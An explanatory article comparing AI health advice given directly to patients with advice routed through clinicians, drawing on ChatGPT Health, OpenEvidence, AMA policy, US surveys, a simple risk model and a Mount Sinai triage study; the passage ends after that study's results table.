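# AI health advice given directly to patients or through a doctor: the safety trade-offs

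## How do consumer health chatbots differ from AI tools that work through a doctor?

A health chatbot is an AI system that answers questions about symptoms, test results, medicines and treatments in ordinary language. Most current ones run on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text how to respond to what users type. Some chatbots answer the public directly, and people can act on the reply without any health professional seeing it. Others answer doctors and nurses, who decide what to do with the reply. A smaller group talks to patients while a clinician watches, reviews or approves the output.

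A *physician filter* is a rule that a licensed clinician must review an AI answer before it reaches the patient. The usual safety argument for it is that a trained person will notice bad advice before the patient acts on it. The filter takes time and money to run, and it doesn't protect patients who can't get an appointment. How much safety it adds depends on what the clinician can do that the patient and the chatbot cannot.

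### One headache, three arrangements

A woman with a history of migraine gets a severe headache at the gym. It comes on very suddenly, spreads to her neck, and is the worst she has ever had. She vomits once, and two days later she still has the headache. The case comes from Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*, whose writer had one chatbot compose it to test another that doctors use. The woman could reasonably blame migraine, but the cause could also be a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. A doctor needs a brain scan and sometimes further tests to rule that out. The woman wants to know whether to go to the hospital tonight.

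She can put the question to a *consumer chatbot*, an AI system that answers health questions from the public with no clinician reviewing the exchange. She has to supply all the facts without knowing which ones matter. If she types that her migraine has lasted two days and asks what she can take for it, the sudden onset won't come up unless a follow-up question draws it out. The physician Kenny Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, argues that chatbots will have to get much better at asking such questions, because patients may not know what is relevant. Nobody in this exchange can check whether her neck is stiff, order a scan or prescribe a drug, so she can either treat herself with over-the-counter medicine or find a doctor. The chat log stays in her account with the company, and her own doctor will not see it unless she shows it.

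If the patient goes to a doctor instead, the doctor may consult a *clinician tool*, an AI system whose answers go to a health professional. The facts now pass through two people. The patient describes what happened, and the doctor asks about what she left out, examines her, and chooses which details to type into the tool. Usually only the doctor sees the answer, and the patient may never learn that the doctor used the tool. The doctor can also order a scan or write a prescription. The visit goes into the patient's medical record, but the exchange with the tool doesn't have to.

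Gizmodo's writer entered the headache case as careless doctor's notes, and the tool warned of several red flags for a bleed. It also applied the Ottawa rule, a checklist of six features any one of which calls for urgent investigation, and found at least three. One textbook case typed in by a journalist is very thin evidence of reliability, but it helps show what the doctor contributes. The notes included a blood pressure reading and an alertness score, which require an examination, but the woman could have reported the features that point most strongly to a bleed herself (sudden onset, onset during exercise, neck pain). In this case the doctor's questions would matter before the examination did, and she would still need a doctor for the scan.

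*Supervised patient-facing AI* sits between these two arrangements. The AI system talks to the patient, and a clinician watches, reviews or approves what it tells her or recommends. Google's research system AMIE has worked this way. The woman again supplies the facts, but in an interview designed to draw them out. Both she and the clinician can see the output, and the clinician can call her in for an examination or order the scan, and keeps the power to prescribe. Where a hospital or practice runs the system, the transcript can go into its own records. The protection depends partly on whether the clinician approves each message before the patient reads it or reads a summary the next morning. For a bleed around the brain, that difference could decide the outcome.

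According to TechTarget's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Health to all adult U.S. users*, healthcare organizations are adding their own chatbots to patient portals, the websites where patients read their results and write to their doctors. If no clinician reviews the exchange, a chatbot is a consumer chatbot even when it is in a hospital's portal.

### The vocabulary of urgency

The woman's question is one of *triage*, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care and from whom. An emergency nurse who takes her ahead of a man with a sprained ankle is doing triage. The level of care chosen is called the *disposition*. The woman's should be the emergency department, while the man's might be ice and a routine appointment.

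Triage can go wrong in two directions. Telling the woman to rest and see her doctor next week would be *under-triage*, advice to seek less urgent care than the case requires. *Over-triage* is advice to seek more urgent care than necessary, such as sending someone with an ordinary tension headache to the emergency department. Under-triage can be fatal. Over-triage wastes money, can mean a night in a waiting room, and takes some of the staff's attention away from sicker people. Because most complaints are minor, a system that errs toward over-triage will give wrong advice to many more people than one that errs toward under-triage.

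Researchers often measure these errors with *vignettes*, short written patient cases with an agreed correct answer. A vignette might read "sudden worst-ever headache during exercise, stiff neck", with "emergency department" as the answer. Lin describes a test of ChatGPT Health that used 60 of them. Vignettes make systems easy to compare, but their writers have already selected the relevant facts, which someone at home with a headache would have to do herself.

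### OpenAI's health product

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and wellness apps (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). The company admitted a small group of early users, offered everyone else a waitlist, and expected to open the product to all users within weeks. It opened the product more widely on July 23, but only to adults in the United States (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

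By then OpenAI had given up on the separate space, because more than 70 percent of early users' health conversations had taken place outside it. ChatGPT can now draw on a user's connected data in any conversation where it seems relevant, even one about choosing a restaurant. At the July launch, ChatGPT asked permission each time by default. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which is more permissive by default.

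At launch a user could connect four kinds of source:

- Apple Health, the iPhone's store of data from watches and fitness apps
- medical records from supported US hospital systems
- One Medical, a chain of primary care practices
- Function Health, a company that sells laboratory tests

OpenAI has since added Health Connect, the Android counterpart of Apple Health, and by the start of December 2026 it was extending the product to Android phones and desktop computers.

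Connected records supply some of the facts that a patient would otherwise have to provide. The woman with the headache would no longer need to remember her medicines or her last blood pressure reading. If she takes a blood thinner, the chatbot could take that into account, which would matter a great deal. But her records hold nothing about what happened at the gym, and a long history of migraine in them could make the harmless explanation look more likely than it is. OpenAI warns that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, for example by listing a medicine the patient has stopped taking.

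Which ChatGPT model answers a patient depends on whether she pays and when she asks. At the July launch, free users got GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model yet for health. The Decoder's article on this difference was titled *ChatGPT will give you worse health advice if you don't pay*. Two weeks later, OpenAI moved free users to GPT-5.6 Luna (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI reports that every GPT-5.6 model did better than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, its own test of difficult health tasks, so the switch probably narrowed the gap between free and paying users. In October, Moon's *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-6 was on its way to both groups. Counting GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI released in March, free users have had four successive models in about seven months. Any published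 test of "ChatGPT Health" therefore covers one of these models or an earlier one.

OpenAI reports in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that it asked physicians to write replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with the models' replies, reviewing 3,500 replies in all, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians. OpenAI designed and published the comparison itself. The task also limited the physicians to written replies, though much of what a doctor could do for the headache patient can't be done in writing.

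OpenAI's disclaimer is more modest than its results. *Health in ChatGPT*, the product's help page, describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and tells people with urgent symptoms to seek immediate professional help. That instruction helps someone who already knows her symptoms are urgent, but the woman with the headache is asking because she does not know. OpenAI does train its models for her kind of question, and lists recognizing when urgent care may be needed among the improvements in GPT-5.5 Instant. This training does not strictly contradict the disclaimer, because telling someone to go to the emergency department is triage, which does not require naming a disease. But users are left unsure how far to rely on an answer that tells them to stay home.

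A doctor's notes fall under HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, which binds health providers and insurers. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, points out in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that the United States has no general privacy law to cover other health data, so each company sets its own rules for the data it collects. OpenAI, for example, promised in July not to train its models on connected records or on conversations that use them, whatever the user's settings. That promise was still in place in early November, but by the start of December OpenAI had narrowed it to the synced records themselves. Conversations that refer to the records can now be used for training unless the user has switched that off. If a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything that has already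 entered the user's conversations stays there until the user deletes them. ChatGPT cannot write to the records that the user's doctor keeps.

In January 2026, Anthropic announced a health function for its chatbot Claude similar to OpenAI's, according to Smithsonian magazine's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Health can understand users' medical data*. In March, it was available to some Claude users, according to an Associated Press report in the Sentinel Colorado. Both companies tell users that their programs are no substitute for professional care.

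### How many people ask

OpenAI says that 40 million people a day put health questions to ChatGPT in general. The press often misreports what OpenAI's usage figures cover, and the most common error, made in some accounts, is to give this figure as the audience of ChatGPT Health, a separate product. ChatGPT Health could not have had that many users in January, when OpenAI was letting in only a small group of early users. The company's weekly figure from the same month, more than 230 million people, also covers the whole of ChatGPT. The two figures are consistent if some people ask on more than one day a week.

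In July OpenAI raised the weekly figure to more than 300 million people. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* reported this as 300 million questions, which would be far too low, since OpenAI put its health traffic in June at billions of messages a week.

The company produced these counts from its own analysis of conversations, and they include questions about insurance, diet and exercise as well as symptoms. They don't show how many people ask whether they need to see a doctor urgently. As a rough outside check on the scale, TechTarget reports that 29 percent of adults use AI for medical questions, up from 17 percent two years earlier, based on a survey by KFF, a health policy research organization.

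### OpenEvidence and the doctor's side

OpenEvidence has drawn the most attention among the tools for clinicians. A Miami-based startup introduced it in 2024, and it is much like ChatGPT, but for medical professionals. The Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?*, a reprint of a June 2026 New York Times report, describes how it works. The app is free to any government-verified physician in the United States. A doctor can ask a factual question or enter a patient's characteristics and symptoms. The reply lists the most likely diagnoses, then the ones it is most important not to miss, each with links to research articles. For the headache, migraine would probably be in the first group and the bleed in the second.

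OpenEvidence attributes the quality of its answers to its sources. In *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, one of the startup's investors, founder Daniel Nadler says OpenEvidence relies on peer-reviewed medical literature, whereas earlier systems from large technology companies searched the open internet, including health blogs. Advertisements, many of them from drug companies, pay for the service. A doctor may see one in the few seconds before the reply appears, which the company says happens for 5 percent of questions.

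Estimates of how many doctors use the tool vary. NBC News, as cited by Gizmodo, reported that about 65 percent of US doctors used it, in almost 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026. The startup itself counts 30 million questions and consultations in a month. An outside survey of 1,000 physicians in 2025, by the career information service Offcall, found that 45 percent used it. Executives at Mount Sinai in New York learned that year that a third of the system's 9,000 doctors were regular users. The lower figures are older, and use was growing fast, so they do not contradict the higher ones. Even at the lowest figure, many patients' doctors already consult the tool, in some cases without the hospital's knowledge.

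Mount Sinai has since agreed to put a link to OpenEvidence inside its electronic health record, without giving the startup access to patient data. The tool therefore works from what the doctor chooses to type, and OpenEvidence tells doctors to leave out anything that identifies the patient. It lacks any detail the doctor never asked about, just as ChatGPT lacks any detail the patient forgot to mention.

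OpenAI, a competitor of OpenEvidence, sells ChatGPT for Clinicians and ChatGPT for Healthcare, which support HIPAA compliance, unlike the consumer version of ChatGPT. In November 2026, OpenAI added agents that operate healthcare software, as described in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. Because the company now supplies both patients and clinicians, a patient can't tell much from the brand about whether an answer comes through a clinician.

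OpenEvidence blurs the line further because people who are not doctors can try it without creating an account, as Gizmodo's writer did. When a patient does this, the tool is equivalent to a consumer chatbot for safety purposes, because she supplies the facts, nobody examines her, and she is alone when she reads an answer meant for professionals.

The other concerns what doctors do with the citations. Most of the doctors NBC interviewed said they open the links to sources only when a result is unexpected, though the interviews weren't meant to represent the profession. The habit is sensible for a busy doctor, and finding an answer surprising already involves checking it against years of training. But that check catches only errors that look odd. If the reply to the headache case had been a well-phrased paragraph on treating migraine, a tired doctor who already suspected migraine would have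 had no reason to click. Sending the patient home based on that paragraph would be an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Some doctors describe the opposite effect. Ben Long, a physician in Corinth, Mississippi, told the Times that AI makes him question his own assumptions.

Doctors are also less able to rely on surprise to catch a wrong answer when they know little about the condition. Some healthcare providers told NBC they had seen OpenEvidence get answers wrong or exaggerate them, particularly on rare conditions and unusual cases. Nadler says many doctors tell him they used the tool for such cases, with the kind of patient they might see once or twice in a career.

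## Why might a doctor's review prevent bad decisions, and what does waiting for it cost?

A doctor's review of AI advice might prevent bad decisions for five reasons. Doctors ask for facts that the patient didn't know to mention. They can examine the patient and order tests, and they can check the AI's answer against their training. They also control prescriptions and are accountable for their decisions. Some of these advantages may shrink as chatbots improve, and none of them helps a patient who can't get an appointment.

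### What a doctor can add

*Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI* (Khaleej Times, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) describes an older woman who entered the hospital with difficulty breathing. Her doctors believed fluid was building up in her lungs and recommended a drug to flush it out, but a relative wanted to follow ChatGPT's advice and give her more fluids. Benjamin Tolchin, a Yale neurologist and bioethicist who consulted on the case, said the extra fluids could have been life-threatening. The hospital refused to give them, and the family left to look for a provider who would follow the chatbot's advice. The next hospital also refused.

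Tolchin suspects that the relative never mentioned the woman's history of heart failure or the evidence of fluid in her lungs. If so, ChatGPT's advice didn't account for either. Andrew Bean, who studies AI systems at Oxford, says in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, an NPR report, that doctors learn to ask about symptoms that patients hadn't realized they should mention. Chatbots can ask follow-up questions too, but Lin complains that they don't now ask enough of the right ones. If they learn to, this argument for a doctor's review will be weaker.

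The claim about examinations should hold for longer. A chatbot can ask about fluid in the lungs, but somebody has to listen to the chest or take the X-ray. Data from a watch or phone can replace only part of an examination. *AI isn't ready to be your doctor yet* (Hiltzik, 2026) reports that the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT ten years of data from his Apple Watch. The chatbot's warning about his heart was so dire that he went to his cardiologist, who found him in excellent health. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, reviewed the same data and called the warning "baseless."

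The mistaken answer Fowler received led him to the person who could correct it, but if he had been wrongly told that his heart was fine, he would have stayed at home. Doctors who see only the patients who choose to come will therefore correct more false alarms than false reassurances, which are more dangerous. Requiring a clinician to review every answer would cover both kinds of mistake, which is a reason to prefer compulsory review to optional review.

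Having a doctor check a chatbot's answer against their own training is most useful where the two make different mistakes. Adam Rodman, an internist in Boston who researches medical AI, told the Times that chatbots may excel at difficult diagnoses but often struggle with routine decisions, such as whether to stop blood thinners before surgery. They learn mainly from textbooks and published cases, he said, and "a lot of the humdrum stuff that doctors do is not written down." Doctors learn that unwritten part at work, so they may catch a chatbot's mistakes in routine decisions. With rare diseases, the chatbot may have the advantage, because the doctor may never have seen a case.

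Control over prescriptions is a different kind of protection because it works even when the patient disagrees. The relative could not change the woman's treatment without a hospital's cooperation. But this control is much better at preventing patients from starting a treatment than from stopping one. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*, Florida internist Jason Goldman says patients have used chatbot conversations to justify giving up cholesterol drugs, which nobody can make them take. Prescription control also doesn't cover anything sold over the counter.

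Patients can also persuade a doctor with arguments that a chatbot helped them write. Cheryl Reed, a writer in rural Virginia, concluded from her conversations with ChatGPT that amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, was causing her abnormal blood tests. She asked how to persuade her doctor to take her off it, and ChatGPT gave her a five-part plan and a script. The doctor was reluctant but eventually told her she could stop. Amiodarone can have such side effects, so she may well have been right.

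Accountability works less directly. A doctor who approves a dangerous answer may be sued or lose her license, which gives her a reason to check it properly. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main national body for US doctors, puts a lot of weight on this accountability. Its standing policy, reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), calls for a "qualified human in the loop" in medical decisions, with few exceptions, and defines that human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI. This excludes nurse practitioners and pharmacists, so the reviewers are better trained but patients wait longer.

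Under the same policy, a doctor who had no reason to suspect a tool's quality or safety should not be liable for how it performs, and developers should be liable when their autonomous systems fail. That may be fair to doctors, who can't inspect a language model. But it complicates the argument from accountability, because a doctor with this protection has less to lose by approving an answer she hasn't examined closely.

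### Who makes the argument

In June 2026, the AMA adopted further policies under which AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker." According to Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, the policies call for regulations that would make any use of AI in health care physician-led. The AMA's own release applies this demand much more narrowly, to insurers' coverage decisions. A resolution that Tyroch put to the AMA's private practice section would go further on treatment, with model legislation to stop AI from substituting for a physician in prescribing or managing care. The World Medical Association's statement on AI (WMA, 2025) is slightly looser, accepting that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, though always under human accountability.

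The AMA wants doctors to be ready to counsel patients on the limits of AI advice, but it does not try to keep patients away from chatbots. It also publishes suggested prompts, which O'Reilly sets out in *5 prompts to help patients get the most out of AI chatbots*. One has the patient describe her symptoms and then ask which further details would help narrow down the causes, which is a sensible way to get a chatbot to do some of the doctor's questioning. The AMA also tells patients not to rely on chatbots for emergencies, diagnosis or treatment decisions. Like OpenAI's disclaimer, this advice works poorly for someone who can't tell whether she has an emergency.

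Individual clinicians also make the argument, including some who work with the technology. Futurism's *Millions of Americans Are Talking to AI* reports that Marc Succi of Massachusetts General Hospital, who co-authored a test of 21 language models, concluded that off-the-shelf models are "not ready for unsupervised clinical-grade deployment." Topol calls himself an AI optimist and thinks the tools help doctors, but he objects to companies rushing them to patients before testing them enough.

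The AMA represents doctors, and a rule that a doctor must approve every answer would protect their work and income as well as their patients. Companies that sell AI to or through clinicians have a more direct interest:

- OpenEvidence, which lives on advertising to doctors, has reached a valuation of $12 billion, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). "It's not an oracle, it's a tool," its founder Daniel Nadler told the Times, in the article that the Miami Herald reprinted. When a study in Nature Medicine found that general models did better than specialized clinical tools on medical questions, OpenEvidence attacked its methods, as AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports.
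- Counsel Health sells medical AI to health plans. The company opens its white paper, Counsel Health's *Beyond legacy care*, with a rate of unsafe answers from public chatbots, which it gives as an "up to" figure for some models.
- The maker of epocrates, a medical reference for clinicians, advises doctors in epocrates' *Millions of Americans now turn to AI for health advice* (2026) to "clarify, contextualize, and correct" what patients have learned from AI.
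- The physician who wrote KevinMD's *AI chatbots and patient safety need physician design* (2026) is building an AI-assisted urgent care service. The essay takes it for granted that patients will use AI, and asks for tools designed by people who know what can go wrong. A tool could meet that standard without any doctor reviewing its answers.

The argument could still be right despite this, and OpenAI and Anthropic gain in the same way when patients ask their chatbots directly. But readers have reason to check which model a seller's error rate comes from and who chose it.

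### A small model of the trade-off

A simple model makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. It is an illustration only, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that the same patients put the same questions to the same AI system under two arrangements. In the direct arrangement, they read the answers themselves. In the mediated arrangement, a doctor reviews each answer first. Let

- *e* be the share of AI answers that would harm the patient if followed
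- *a* be the share of patients who follow the advice they get
- *c* be the share of harmful answers that the doctor catches
- *n* be the share of safe answers that the doctor turns into harmful ones
- *w* be the share of patients harmed by waiting for a doctor or never reaching one

In the direct arrangement, a patient comes to harm when the answer is harmful and she follows it:

direct risk = *e* · *a*

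In the mediated arrangement, harmful advice can reach her in two ways. The doctor may miss a harmful answer, or may spoil a safe one. The harm from waiting comes on top:

mediated risk = *a* [ *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*n* ] + *w*

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 get a harmful answer from the AI (*e* = 10%). Without a doctor, 60 of them follow it (*a* = 60%), so the direct risk is 6.0%. With a doctor, 70 of the 100 harmful answers are caught (*c* = 70%), but the doctor makes 9 of the 900 safe ones harmful (*n* = 1%). That leaves 39 patients with harmful advice, of whom about 23 follow it. Waiting harms another 20 (*w* = 2%). The total is about 43, or 4.3%, which is lower than the direct risk.

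If waiting harms 4% of patients instead of 2%, the risk of getting advice through a doctor rises to 6.3%. That makes it riskier than direct advice, even though the doctor's review is as good as before.

Finally, if *w* returns to 2% and a better AI system gives harmful answers only 3% of the time, the direct risk falls to 1.8% and the mediated risk to 3.1%. Even a doctor who caught every harmful answer and never made a safe one harmful could not bring the mediated risk below the direct risk, because waiting alone would still harm 2% of patients. With the doctor as assumed, slightly more than half of the harmful advice that reaches patients consists of safe answers that the doctor has made harmful.

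More generally, the filter reduces harm only if

*w* < *a* [ *e* · *c* − (1 − *e*)*n* ]

The break-even point for *w* is about 3.7% with the first set of numbers and about 0.7% with the better AI system. By this calculation, a doctor's review gets harder to justify if chatbots keep improving and waiting times don't.

The model's biggest omission is the benefit of correct advice. It counts only harms, so a chatbot that gave a harmless but useless reply to every question would have a direct risk of zero. A patient who correctly learns tonight that she should go to the emergency department benefits a lot, and one who correctly learns that her rash will clear up benefits a little. The model also treats all harms as equal, so a needless appointment counts as much as a missed brain hemorrhage. A doctor's review is worth more than the model implies if doctors catch the gravest errors most reliably,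 and less if the people harmed by waiting are mostly those with serious illness.

Using the same *e* in both arrangements may overstate the mediated risk. A doctor questions the patient before typing anything, so a clinician tool may get a fuller description and return fewer harmful answers. Using the same *a* could be wrong in either direction. Patients might follow a doctor more readily than a chatbot, and if *a* were 80% instead of 60%, the mediated risk in the first example would be 5.1%. But trust in doctors has dropped. In a survey cited in Patient Care Online's *Patient AI Use and the Decline of Physician Trust*, 40.1% of US adults had a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals in January 2024, down from 71.5% in April 2020. The model also slightly overstates the mediated risk because it counts people who never reach a doctor as if a doctor had advised them.

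### When the alternative is nothing

Critics of the filter mostly accept that chatbots make mistakes a doctor might catch. Their objection concerns *w*. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, and has written a book on AI in health care, encourages patients to use chatbots. He told NPR that the advice is "substantially better than nothing," and better than a second cousin's. In the Times article, he pointed out that Americans sometimes wait months for a specialist, pay hundreds of dollars a visit, and feel that nobody takes their concerns seriously. He doesn't think AI replaces a doctor, but he said that "in many cases, the alternative is either bad or nothing."

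Wendy Goldberg, a 79-year-old retired lawyer in Los Angeles, got no usable answer when she asked her doctor how much protein she should eat for her bones. The doctor recommended an "adequate" amount. The doctor also advised her to stop smoking, avoid alcohol and exercise regularly, though she didn't smoke or drink and already worked out three times a week. ChatGPT gave her a daily figure in grams within seconds. That figure may not have been right for her, and she said she didn't really trust the chatbot.

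If a doctor had to review every answer, a patient with no doctor would get no answer, right or wrong. Laura Adams, a senior adviser to the National Academy of Medicine, argues in Scientific American that AI advice should be compared with the care people actually get, which may be none. Dave deBronkart, a patient advocate, told the Times much the same. On this view, a chatbot that does worse than a doctor could still help these patients if it does better than whatever they would otherwise use.

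Robert Shpiner, a physician at UCLA, applied the point to his own profession in "Why Patients Ask the Chatbot First," a July 2026 commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine. "The attraction is not that the tool is wise but that it is available," he wrote, as quoted in Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026). He accepts the warnings about accuracy and wants more regulation, but thinks the warnings leave out why people ask. According to GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026), the commentary treats chatbot use as a sign of failing access to care. Another clinician interprets the trend the same way in KevinMD's *3 fixes for primary care access in the ChatGPT era* (2026).

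The claim that AI advice is "better than nothing" still has to be tested, and few people who ask a chatbot have no other source of advice. They can search the web, ask a pharmacist or call a relative. In a poll by KFF (2026), 68 percent of US adults had looked for health information through a search engine in the past year, and 32 percent had used AI. A web search is probably the fairest comparison for most chatbot users.

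### What the surveys found

That KFF poll is one of two large American surveys published in 2026 that asked people why they use AI for health. The polling company Gallup ran the other with West Health, a group of nonprofits that works on health care costs, and West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) gives the results.

| | KFF | West Health and Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,343 US adults, Feb–Mar 2026 | 5,660 US adults, Oct–Dec 2025 |
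| Have used AI for health | 32%, in the past year | 25%, at any time |
| Basis for the reasons below | Users in the past year, "major reasons" only | Users in the past 30 days, any reason |
| Wanted a quick answer | 65% | 71% |
| Could not afford a visit | 19% | 14% |
| Did not want to pay for a visit | – | 27% |
| No provider or no appointment | 18% | 16% |
| No time to make an appointment | – | 21% |
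| Wanted help outside normal hours | – | 42% |

The two surveys asked different questions but agree fairly well on cost and access. Roughly one user in six gives the lack of a provider as a reason, and a similar share can't afford one. So most users could eventually see a doctor instead of using the chatbot. A Pew survey, cited in an Associated Press report on PBS, is consistent with this. About 85 percent of adults get health information from health care providers at least sometimes, and about two in ten from chatbots. These findings limit how widely Wachter's point applies, though he only claimed it for "many cases."

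People's reasons for turning to AI differ widely by age and income. Among AI users under 30 in KFF's poll, 38 percent named the lack of a provider or appointment as a major reason, compared with 6 percent of those aged 50 and older. In Gallup's survey, 32 percent of people with household incomes below $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2 percent of those earning $180,000 or more. KFF's poll reached only 458 AI users, so its estimates for age groups are rough, but a 32-point gap is too wide to be due to chance. Requiring a doctor's review of all AI health advice would probably burden young and poor people the most.

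Many of the 42 percent who wanted help outside normal hours presumably have a doctor and insurance, but that doctor can't help them on a Saturday night. Waiting until Monday is a nuisance for someone with a sore knee, but it could be fatal for the woman with the sudden headache, whose options that night are the chatbot, a phone line and the emergency department.

In KFF's poll, 58 percent of those who had used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42 percent of those who had asked about mental health. These figures are hard to interpret because many of the others may not have needed to follow up. The poll also found that 16 percent of all adults had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to seek medical care, a decision where a wrong answer is most likely to keep a sick person at home.

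Gallup asked more directly whether AI information or advice had led people not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen," and 14 percent of recent users said yes. The full question is in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*. West Health adds that 84 percent still saw a provider. That figure appears to be the share who answered no, which would include people who had no visit in mind or no doctor to visit. It is therefore weak evidence that 84 percent got medical care.

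The number of people behind the 14 percent is also uncertain. In Gallup's own article, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese project it to about 14 million adults. Futurism arrived at just over nine million, which is 14 percent of the 66 million adults who have ever used AI for health. Gallup's projection implies about 100 million users in the past month, more than the 66 million who have ever used it. Gallup must have put the question to a broader group than the one in four adults who reported ever using AI for health, because 2,407 people answered it, more than 40 percent of the sample. One possible explanation is that people may forget the AI built into web searches, which 55 percent of recent users had relied on, when a pollster first asks about AI tools and chatbots.

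If patients could recognize bad advice, they could reject it without a doctor's review. In a second poll, KFF (2026) interviewed 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29 percent use AI for health at least monthly, the figure TechTarget reported. Of these regular users, 69 percent were confident that they could tell true health information from false in a chatbot's answers, but a poll can't measure whether they are right. In Gallup's survey, 22 percent of users said AI had helped them identify a health problem earlier, while 11 percent of recent users said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe. The 11 percent excludes anyone who got unsafe advice and didn't notice.

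### Two kinds of delay

The average wait to see a provider is 31 days, and 100 million Americans have no usual source of care, according to TechTarget. Nicole Lamoureaux, who heads the National Association of Free and Charitable Clinics, expects the number of uninsured people to grow as health insurance subsidies lapse and the rules change for Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes.

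These figures count days and people, but the model is based on the share of patients who come to harm while they wait. A month's delay makes no difference to most sore knees but may matter a great deal for a lump. KFF's first poll gives a rough idea of what the invented values of *w* would mean. If the only people harmed were the 18 percent who had no provider or appointment, a *w* of 2% would require about one in nine of them to come to harm because they got no answer. At the break-even point of 3.7%, it would be about one in five. That rate is far too high for questions about protein but might be too low for chest pain.

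*w* also changes when the rules do. John Pandolfino, a reflux specialist at Northwestern University, says in The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026) that most patients worried about reflux had to wait weeks to see him, and that a good proportion of them had milder cases that didn't need him, so he built an AI system called GERDBot. A rule that sent every chatbot answer past a doctor would add easy cases to queues like his, and people with serious illness would wait longer. Chatbots can also lengthen the queue. Fowler's false alarm took up a cardiologist's time, and one doctor told Scientific American that he may spend the first 10 minutes of a 15-minute appointment talking a patient out of what GPT recommended.

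Supporters of the filter can reasonably answer the access objection by saying that quick, cheap access to wrong advice also delays care. Patient Care Online describes doctors who see patients late because an AI tool or an online influencer had made worrying symptoms seem normal. It gives no count, but Gallup's 14 percent suggests that this mechanism is common. How much harm it does depends on how many of the skipped visits were necessary, which Gallup did not ask. The model counts this delay in *e* · *a*, as harm from following bad advice, and counts the delay caused by the filter itself in *w*.

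To keep the benefit and avoid this risk, Rodman recommends using AI shortly before or after a doctor's visit and discourages using it to triage emergencies. That is good advice for people who have a visit to prepare for, but it does little for those who use a chatbot because they can't get an appointment.

Shpiner has suggested an arrangement for those of them who are registered with a practice. The practice would offer its own AI system, patients could ask it questions overnight, and staff would review the exchanges within 24 to 36 hours. He compares this to emergency departments where a nurse checks the previous day's discharges for anything missed. The patient gets an answer at once, so *w* shrinks to almost nothing, but the reviewer can only prevent harms that take longer to develop than the review takes. The review would come soon enough to correct a wrong answer about a cholesterol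 drug. But if the woman with the headache reads at eleven at night that she probably has a migraine, a call the next afternoon may come too late.

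## How often are chatbots' health answers wrong or unsafe?

The model in the last section used an invented figure of 10% for *e*, the share of AI answers that would harm a patient who followed them. Nobody has measured *e* directly. Published error rates range from zero to more than half, depending on which questions the researchers asked and what they counted as an error. The most quoted figure, that ChatGPT Health missed 52% of emergencies, is based on only two diagnoses.

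### The Mount Sinai test

The 52 percent figure comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. They questioned ChatGPT Health on January 9–11, starting two days after OpenAI announced it, and logged the underlying model as a thinking version of GPT-5 mini. OpenAI has since moved its users to other models.

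The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added test results, vital signs or examination findings. The team gave ChatGPT Health 16 variants of each of these 60 versions and collected 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care (such as having no insurance), and whether there was an "anchoring" statement, such as someone playing down the symptoms.

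ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. To set the correct level, three physicians on the team rated every vignette independently, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. They agreed closely, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For half of the vignettes they settled on a single correct level, and for the other half they accepted either of two neighboring levels. The headline results cover only the half with a single correct level:

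| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

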